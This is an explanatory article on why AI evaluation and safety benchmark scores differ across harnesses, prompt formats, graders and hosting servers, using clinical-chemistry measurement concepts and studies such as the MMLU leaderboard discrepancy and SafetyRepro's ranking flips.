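# Making AI safety evaluation scores comparable across harnesses, laboratories and graders

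## What an evaluation score depends on, and the basic terms of measurement

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run automatically. Software sends the model hundreds or thousands of test items, marks the answers and reports one number, usually the percentage that passed. A benchmark is a named set of items that many people use. Some benchmarks measure capability in areas such as biology or programming. Safety benchmarks measure things like how often a model helps with a harmful request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions.

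Two laboratories can run the same model on the same benchmark items and publish different scores, because producing a score involves many decisions and the field has few common rules for making them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in January 2026 and wrote in its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Clinical chemistry, the branch of medicine that measures substances in blood and urine, has long worked on the similar problem of hospitals reporting different values for the same blood. Much of the vocabulary below comes from that field.

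### From test item to published score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The dataset supplies each question and its four possible answers, which are the same everywhere. Whoever runs the test decides nearly everything after that. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, shows this stage by stage in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

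The harness, the software that presents items and computes the score, first wraps the question in text. The exact wording and layout of that text, with any worked examples, make up the prompt format. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses on this benchmark. Only two tell the model to think step by step, and only two require a last line with "Answer:" and a letter. The default temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, ranges from 0 to 1 across the four.

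The prompt then goes to a server. The serving stack is the hardware, software and settings that use the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to produce text. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator has to choose among many hosting companies. Epoch AI found that some cut answers off earlier than their advertised limits, and an answer that stops before the final letter usually gets no credit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that even at temperature zero the text can vary from run to run because of how servers batch requests.

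The model then writes its output, often a long stretch of reasoning with an answer at the end. The evaluator has already chosen how much reasoning and how many attempts to allow. The harness must find the answer in the text, typically by matching a pattern. A pattern that matches "Answer: C" will miss a reply that ends "so the third option is right", and someone has to decide whether the reply counts as wrong.

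The grader decides whether an answer passes. This is trivial when the answer is a letter that can be checked against an answer key. Free text is hard to grade because one correct idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Evaluators get around it by restricting the possible answers, paying people to mark them, or using another model as the grader. A question like "is this reply harmful?" has no answer key, so the instructions to the grader largely determine what counts as harmful.

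The last step is aggregation, which combines the individual marks into one figure. MMLU, a popular knowledge test, covers 57 subjects. An evaluator can average over all its questions or over the 57 subject scores, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice shifts the result by several percentage points. If the model had several attempts at each item, the evaluator can average the attempts' scores or count the item as passed if any attempt succeeded.

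An agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. Its score also depends on its scaffold, which is the tools, instructions and control loop around the model. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 15% for one model on a programming benchmark.

A configuration is one complete set of these choices. A score describes a model together with a configuration, though published tables usually list only the model's name.

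### Why comparability matters for safety

Companies and regulators make decisions by comparing safety scores with those of earlier models and with thresholds, which are levels of capability or misbehavior that call for extra safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons between systems, more precise capability thresholds and smaller safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already formally requires model evaluations to be reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

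A difference in scores caused by the evaluation's configuration can be mistaken for a difference in risk. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a test in which one grader model graded DeepSeek V3's responses under twelve wordings of its instructions. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Under a hypothetical regulatory limit of 25%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed or failed depending on how the grader's instructions were worded.

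Comparisons over time have the same weakness. A developer that changes its harness between two generations of a model cannot tell from the two scores how much of the difference comes from the model. Outsiders often cannot rerun the older model to check. Biderman and colleagues cite the first Llama models, whose developers had to copy the scores of two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from technical reports because neither model was publicly available. They also note that published evaluations serve as advertising, which puts developers under pressure to pick flattering setups. In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, that pressure would presumably favor low scores.

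### Random error and bias

Some disagreement between scores is due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have been a little easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently on different tries. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

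For a pass rate, the usual estimate of this random error takes one line. If each item passes with probability p, a single result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has that variance divided by n. The square root is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 77% on 198 items has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 71% to 83%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score, which can keep readers from mistaking noise for a real difference. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 198 questions.

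The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they are not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that methods of this type usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, so the 3 points above may be somewhat too low.

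An analyst who compares two models question by question can detect much smaller differences than the formula suggests, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of the problems, pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12 points to between 2 and 4.

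Bias here means an error that pushes a score in the same direction every time, not the prejudice that some safety benchmarks measure. Suppose a model answers 77% of questions correctly, but the harness fails to recognize one correct answer in ten. The score will settle near 69%, and ten thousand more questions would not correct it. The standard error would not reflect the gap either, because it does not include bias. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general rule that repetition can reduce random error but not systematic bias, which is why a second measurement with a different instrument is so useful.

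The choice of harness can change rankings and trends because a harness can bias some models' scores more than others. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. Switching from one style to the other raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14. This is a model-by-harness interaction, meaning that the gap between two ways of running the test depends on the model, so no single correction converts one set of scores into the other.

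We cannot say which of the two prompt styles is biased, because bias is measured against a correct score, and nobody has defined one.

### One blood sample, two hospitals

Clinical chemists have had to define such values. Suppose a nurse draws blood from a fasting patient, divides it between two tubes and sends them to two hospitals for a glucose test. One hospital reports 6.8 millimoles per liter and the other 7.3. The usual cutoff for diabetes is 7.0, so the diagnosis depends on which hospital's result the doctor uses. Theodorsson and Vonsky (2022) warn in *Metrological traceability and equivalence of measurement results in Laboratory Medicine* that a clinician who wrongly assumes two laboratories' results are equivalent can make a diagnostic error.

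Before anyone can say which hospital is right, they have to specify the quantity being measured. "Glucose" is too vague, because blood cells go on consuming glucose in the tube, so the concentration is lower an hour after the blood is drawn. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* discusses the definition of a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". Here, the measurand might be the glucose concentration in the patient's plasma when the nurse drew the blood. The instrument may respond to a different quantity. *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the official vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), gives the example of a steel rod. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the reading needs a correction.

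Even a simple pass rate on a benchmark can estimate two different measurands, or quantities being measured. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on similar questions in general. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are then treated as fixed and their selection adds no random variation.

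Each hospital runs a routine procedure that is fast and cheap and uses an automated analyzer, and the two analyzers may well use different chemistry. A reference measurement procedure is slower, fully specified and thoroughly studied, and laboratories judge routine procedures by its results. Few hospitals could run one every day, so they use a reference material instead, which is a stable sample with an assigned value. The hospital measures the sample, compares the reading with the assigned value and adjusts the analyzer.

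Theodorsson and Vonsky define traceability as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that ties a result, such as a patient's test result, to a reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty, and the amount it adds is recorded. A later section follows a real chain for hemoglobin A1c. The reference at the top of the chain can be a material that laboratories have agreed to treat as the standard, rather than a physical unit. Laboratories have to rely on such a material for thyrotropin, a hormone whose molecules vary between patients and with disease, because nobody can prepare one pure form that represents everyone's.

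Traceable results can still disagree, because their chains may lead to different references or accumulate too much uncertainty. The reference material may also lack commutability, which means that two procedures relate to each other on the material as they do on ordinary patient samples. Suppose two analyzers agree on fresh blood, but a processed reference material with an assigned value of 7.0 reads 7.0 on the first and 7.7 on the second, because a preservative interferes with the second one's chemistry. If the hospital using the second analyzer adjusts it downward to match the assigned value, its patients' results will come out about 9% too low and will no longer agree with the first analyzer's. Chemists have a formal test for commutability, which is described later.

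AI safety testing has little of this apparatus. Yu and colleagues compare it with thermometers, whose readings agree because their scales are set by physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard, and few attempt traceable calibration.

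### Comparable scores and valid scores

Two laboratories' scores for the same model are comparable if they agree closely enough that using one instead of the other would not change any decision. This is roughly the standard for equivalence in medicine, where Theodorsson and Vonsky require that differences between results on the same samples not change the clinical interpretation. A score is valid if the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores can be comparable without being valid, as when two hospitals agree on a patient's glucose level but use it as a measure of kidney function.

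*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares asking someone to name the capital of Laos with asking them to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions give evidence about the person's knowledge of geography, but the second can be answered by elimination. Two laboratories could therefore reproduce each other's multiple-choice scores and still both be wrong about what a model can recall.

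The same gap appears in safety tests. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model that scores 90% on a benchmark of social bias can score 99% on the same questions without the answer options. If every laboratory agreed to keep the options, or to drop them, their scores would no longer differ for this reason, but we still wouldn't know which score better describes the model's behavior with real users.

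Making scores reproducible sometimes conflicts with finding out what a model is capable of. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade all models the same way in every comparison, but it allows more flexibility in prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's capabilities learns little from a prompt that works badly with that model, and may need to adapt it. This is often true of dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what a skilled user could get a model to do. A laboratory that insists on identical prompts for every model may then get reproducible scores that understate the risk.

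## One multiple-choice test run through different harnesses and prompt formats

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face. In 2023, users noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA, scored much lower on the MMLU knowledge test there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software used to run the test. Meta's researchers had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, while the leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

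Hugging Face ran eight models through the Berkeley code, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's harness. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the Berkeley code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

### Three ways to read an answer

All three harnesses gave the model the same questions, each preceded by five worked examples. The surrounding text differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's harness left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. The harnesses differed much more in how they read the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A harness can read those probabilities directly, or it can let the model write a response and look for the answer in the text.

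One MMLU question is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The correct option, A, is that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. Option D, that it reduced global use of the US dollar, is shorter. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" a model gives the token "It" a probability of 35%, because all four options begin with that word. The letter A gets 25%, B gets 8%, C gets 5%, D gets 4%, and other tokens share the rest. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

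The Berkeley code compares only the four letters. A is the most probable of them, so the model gets the point.

HELM scores the text the model generates, which here begins with the most probable token, "It". That isn't the letter A, so the model gets no credit. The five worked examples make this outcome rarer, because each has a letter after "Answer:".

EleutherAI's harness, in its January 2023 version, calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word be one token with a probability of 0.4. Option A has 12 words after the letter and option D has 8:

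A: 0.25 × 0.4¹² ≈ 0.000004

D: 0.04 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.000026

D comes out about six times as probable as A, and the model loses the point because the correct answer is long. A harness can adjust for length by averaging the tokens' log probabilities. A then averages −0.95 and D averages −1.17, so the model gets the point.

These are the scores that Hugging Face obtained, in percent:

| Model | Berkeley code (letter probabilities) | HELM (generated text) | EleutherAI harness (whole-answer probabilities) |
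|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is below half a point and chance cannot explain the large gaps. Scores from the Berkeley code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points. Whole-answer scoring lowers the strong models' scores, raises the weak models' scores, and moves Falcon 40B from third place to first. This is another model-by-harness interaction, which becomes a problem for calibration later.

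The three weakest models score close to 25% when the harness reads letters, which is what guessing would give, and 33% to 35% when it reads whole answers. My guess is that these models had not learned to connect a letter with its option but could still tell, a little better than chance, which text was plausible. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the reading method separately, so the table doesn't prove that the reading method caused the difference, but it is hard to believe that a missing subject line lowers a model's score by 15 points.

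Contributors then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the Berkeley code, and the leaderboard reran its models. The scores would now agree, but nobody had shown that letter probabilities were the better measure. Hugging Face worried that this measure helps weak models too much, since a model gets the point even if it would have written a word that isn't one of the options.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) describes another variant, cloze scoring, in which the harness shows the model the question with a single answer, records how probable that answer is, and repeats this for the other answers. The model cannot compare the options because it never sees them together. With many commercial models, evaluators cannot choose among scoring methods. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that they read the letter the model writes because companies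 such as Anthropic did not give outsiders access to token probabilities.

### Three models ranked for safety in 48 configurations

MMLU measures knowledge. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, asked if choices of this kind can also change which of two models looks safer. They took three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They ran these on five benchmarks related to alignment and varied four things:

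- the prompt template: a bare question, a role instruction, detailed multiple-choice instructions, or a request to think step by step
- the number of worked examples: zero, three or five
- the decoding, meaning how the software picks each token: always the most probable one, or random sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7, with scores averaged over five runs
- the scoring: a pattern that extracts a label from the model's text, or a comparison of the candidate answers' probabilities

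Sampling doesn't affect probabilities, so scoring by probability needs only one decoding setting. This leaves 36 configurations that score text and 12 that score probabilities, 48 in total. Four of the benchmarks use all 48. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, works only with probabilities, so it uses 12. Across three models, this makes 612 cells, each with its own score.

To summarize the grid, Li and colleagues define a flip rate for each pair of models. Let |C| be the number of configurations, N+ the number in which model A scores higher than model B, and N− the number in which it scores lower. Then

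flip rate = min(N+, N−) / |C|

If model A wins in 30 of 48 configurations, model B wins in 16 and they tie in 2, the flip rate is 16/48, meaning that 33% of configurations contradict the usual result. The rate is zero if one of the models never wins, and it cannot exceed 50%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flip rate of the least stable pair | Orderings of the three models that occur (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
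| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | recognizing implicit hate | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, these three models rank in every possible order, depending on the configuration. The developer of any one of them could find a defensible-looking configuration in which its own model comes first, and another in which a chosen rival comes last.

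I would not read too much into the count of six orderings. The flip rate counts a lead of one question out of 295 as a win, so two models of nearly equal quality will often change places without it meaning much. One of the six also appears only with sampling at temperature 0.7, which Li and colleagues classify as a stress setting that no benchmark or harness uses by default.

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across the grid. Switching from text-based to probability-based scoring, with everything else fixed, changed it by up to 46.8 points. Mistral passed a 50% threshold on the same benchmark in 24 of the 48 configurations.

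Some of the instability comes from mixing the two scoring methods. With probability scoring alone, the three models rank in the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 configurations, but with text scoring alone, the least stable pair of models still swaps order in 36%. On XSTest, text scoring alone produces all six possible orderings.

Li and colleagues also found eight bugs when they audited their code. The worst one affected prompts that exceeded the length limit, usually because they contained five worked examples. The software silently cut off the end of these prompts, including the test question, so the model had to answer a question it had never received. Fixing the bugs changed some scores by as much as 51 points, though nothing in the table of results had indicated a problem.

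### The same settings in three packages

Li and colleagues then tried to hold the configuration constant and change only the harness. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B through EleutherAI's harness, HELM, and Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. Each run used 300 questions, no worked examples and no random sampling. The model scored 46.0% on TruthfulQA in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. Only HELM and Inspect included BBQ, on which the model scored 91.0% and 68.3%, a difference of 22.7 points.

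The three packages did not draw the same questions. But with 300 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 4 points, so question choice can explain only a small part of the gap.

According to Li and colleagues, the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and uses a separate table to look up which letter is right. HELM, they say, joins the options into the prompt and ranks the results by likelihood. Mai and Liang, who belong to the HELM project, instead say that the method of the same name reads the letter the model generates.

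A clinical chemist would say that the packages have different measurands, meaning that they measure different quantities. Nobody can say which harness is right until someone specifies whether the quantity of interest is the model's ranking of full answers, its choice of letter or its written reply. Publishing the settings isn't enough either. All three runs used the same model, decoding and number of examples, so readers of a report that listed these settings would have had no warning of the 20-point difference. Li and colleagues could not work out how much of the gap came from the prompt, the scoring and so on, because that would have required rewriting the tasks inside each package.

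These results come from small models, which in the main grid were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. The compression seems to matter little for rankings. When Li and colleagues repeated 54 cells at 16 bits, the median score changed by 1.7 points and the order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, although one score moved by more than 20 points. They used one fixed set of questions per benchmark. On TruthfulQA they also tried three smaller subsets in a few configurations, and the order did not change.

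Model size may matter more. In a follow-up with four configurations, Li and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with the 32-billion-parameter version. With the larger model, the spread between the highest and lowest score shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 on XSTest but grew from 49.4 to 63.1 on TruthfulQA. The larger Yi model showed the same pattern. The study's most striking result, the six orderings on XSTest, might well disappear with bigger models, while the large spread on TruthfulQA looks likely to persist.

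### Cases where independent runs agree

Most published comparisons show much closer agreement than this. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU on 25 models with a standard prompt in 2024, their results differed from the developers' scores by a median of 1.2 points and a maximum of 5.0.

All eight proprietary models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 and PaLM 2) scored lower in the rerun than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher. The companies may have chosen setups that favored their models. Mai and Liang mention that Google advertised 90.0% for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate prompting method, next to a GPT-4 score obtained with ordinary prompting; with ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. But a standard prompt can also suit a model poorly. Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences until the evaluators added an instruction to answer with only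 a letter. I don't think the data can distinguish between these explanations.

Epoch AI reports similar agreement on GPQA-Diamond, where developers' published scores match independent runs. In its own test, gpt-oss at high reasoning effort scored 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. Repeating the same setup produced about as much variation. Epoch AI concludes that for modern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the prompt typically matters little on simple benchmarks, and the choice of hosting company matters more.

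That conclusion seems right to me, but the test is weak. Two independent runs of 198 questions must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a real effect of 4 or 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A check from September 2026 gives a better idea of how much scores normally disagree. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) developed diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. To check their harness, they rescored four existing models and compared the results with 18 published scores. The median gap was about two points. On MMLU, the only multiple-choice test in the comparison, the three gaps were 0.0, 0.2 and 2.0 points.

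Two of the 18 gaps were above 13 points, both on programming tests:

- Dream-7B had a published score of 57.9% on HumanEval and got 44.5% in the rerun. Its developers had sampled at a nonzero temperature, let the model continue past the usual stopping points, and cleaned up the resulting code with a separate program before testing it.
- Dream-Coder-7B had a published score of 75.9% on MBPP and got 62.4%. Its developers had used a 378-problem version of the test, and Xue and colleagues used a 500-problem version.

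A careful reader of the methods could find the cause of each gap, and neither comes from chance or the models' weights. In the MBPP case, the two groups gave the model different tests with the same name, so their scores don't measure the same thing. An average over the 18 comparisons would hide these problems. A reader who knows that harnesses "usually agree within two points" can't tell whether a particular pair of scores is one of the sixteen ordinary cases or one of the two bad ones.

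Another cause that one can check for is models failing to follow the required answer format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own scores with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. On ten, the two sets of scores ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation). On the other four, where models often broke the format, the average was 0.25. Only three models appear in both sets, so these correlations are rough.

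### Does the wording of the prompt still matter?

"Prompt sensitivity" means that a model's score changes when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but the task does not. Older studies found large effects. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues that found differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of the models. The same paper also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

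Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 options such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, the difference between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could rank any of the three models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69% over all the characters, so the very low scores must have been exceptions. Telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect improved scores, by 14 points in Qwen's case.

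Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring rather than the models. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates. On multiple-choice tests, they first scored the open models using the probabilities of the answer options. Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. They also let the models write out their answers and had another model judge whether each one matched the answer key. This reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores across templates from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

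In the worked example above, if a new template makes the model more likely to begin with "It" or "The answer is", the letter probabilities shift and a rigid pattern fails to match, although a reader would still recognize the same answer. But a good fixed rule can do as well as a model grader. On MATH, where the rule-based grader checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, Hua and colleagues found that rankings were equally stable with either grader.

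There are two reasons for caution. On the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changes the grader and also switches from probabilities to written text, so it doesn't show which change helped. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues got the same ranking every time by reading probabilities but not by pattern matching on text, so reading probabilities isn't always the less stable method.

A stable average score can also hide answers that change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, changing the template changed whether the answer was right, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This matters little to someone who wants an overall percentage, but more to someone who needs to know whether a model will ever give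 a particular dangerous answer.

The best evidence that reasoning models' scores are stable across prompts comes from a law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions with three very different prompts: a plain question, a detailed procedure with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Ku also ran a formal equivalence test, which is more informative than failing to find a difference, and confirmed that the prompts' effects on these two models' scores were within 2 points.

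A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so these figures may somewhat overstate the models' consistency. The two smallest models had more room because they scored only around 60%. On a single complete test of 77 questions, one of them went from 53% to 70% when the prompt changed. On the 1,037 questions, which come from ten other tests of this kind, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. The 17-point change was probably noise rather than prompt sensitivity, and I suspect the same is true of some effects in the older literature.

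In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded how far each model's score fell under the worst alteration of each type. Typos and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. A single alteration changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

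Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by almost 6 points here, although completely different prompts made no difference to it on the law test. The main reason may well be that Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, whereas Ku let it think before answering, though the questions were also different and the score had more room to fall. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition once and reported the worst result of each group, so their figures include some random variation. The effect of a typo in the question, unlike that of a harness's choice of template, is better evidence of how a model copes with careless users than of why two laboratories disagree.

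Other recent tests are split in the same way. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares 262 prompts from a test of model behavior with reworded versions and finds no reliable shift in any of four models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) replaces HELM's standard prompts with more elaborate ones, such as prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose by 6% on average across six models, and the rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks. Modern models respond in roughly the same way when a prompt is paraphrased, but asking them to reason first changes the task.

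Harnesses can also fail in new ways with newer models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One benchmark's software stopped the model at the first line break, a sensible way to collect a one-line answer from an older model. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it answered and graded an empty reply. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

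Most effects in the audit were far smaller. Switching between scoring probabilities and scoring generated text changed the affected models' scores by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. Changing the rule that extracts the answer had a median effect of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. When Berriche and colleagues ran everything through one standardized harness, nine of the ten models still moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. They present this harness, which uses a model to extract and judge the answers, as a tool for finding such errors, not as the correct way to score.

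Anyone who reads the raw outputs can easily spot an error like the one with Qwen3.6, because most of them are blank. In a test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators could easily overlook such an error because they hope for a score near zero.

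## The same model weights on different servers

A laboratory that has settled on a harness and a prompt still has to run the model somewhere, and many companies host copies of models with downloadable weights. In August 2025, the company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and hosting services, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts. It used AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. As its page on the model, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, explains, each host's copy takes the whole test 32 times. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces the median scores, in percent:

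| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Azure's median run had four fewer correct answers than the best hosts' runs. The random error of an average score over 32 runs is roughly 1 point, so chance can't explain a gap that large, though it might explain Parasail's. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so it arguably served a different model. Without it, the first results span 13 points.

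A Microsoft engineer attributed Azure's score to an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It ignored Artificial Analysis's request for high reasoning effort and used medium effort. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after it updated the software.

### How a server changes the answer

Errors can first arise before the model generates any text. A chat template puts the conversation into the fixed layout that a chat model needs, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. If the server handles either step differently from what the evaluator intended, the model receives a different prompt.

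In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in five inference programs, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They applied the chat template themselves and told Ollama, one of the five programs, to pass the text on unchanged, but Ollama still added an extra start-of-text marker at the front. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 74.3% to 82.6%.

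Default sampling settings can also change a score, because the program fills in its own value for any setting the evaluator leaves out. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. This works poorly for mathematics, where a solution has to keep repeating the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, from 61.9% to 73.5%. Removing the extra marker, tested separately, raised it by 7.4 points. The reference score was 78.5%, so the two corrections together may well account for the whole gap of 16.6 points.

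Hosts also limit the length of a response, which can cut off the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2, run on the hosts with the tightest limits, scored at most half as much as an unrestricted copy on 250 hard academic questions.

Even with the same input, settings and length limit, two servers can round numbers differently. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers, added in two different orders:

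(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 1.0043, which BF16 rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027: the first sum rounds to 1.0, and so does the second

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and different hardware or software may add them in a different order. The order can change the result because computers round sums. For example, some numbers are too small to change 1.0 when added to it one at a time, but adding them together first can make a sum just large enough to raise the result to the next value the computer can represent.

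The resulting error is usually harmless, because the most probable token stays the most probable. It can change the response when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. The two responses differed from that word on. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and have many near-ties, so their responses have many chances to diverge.

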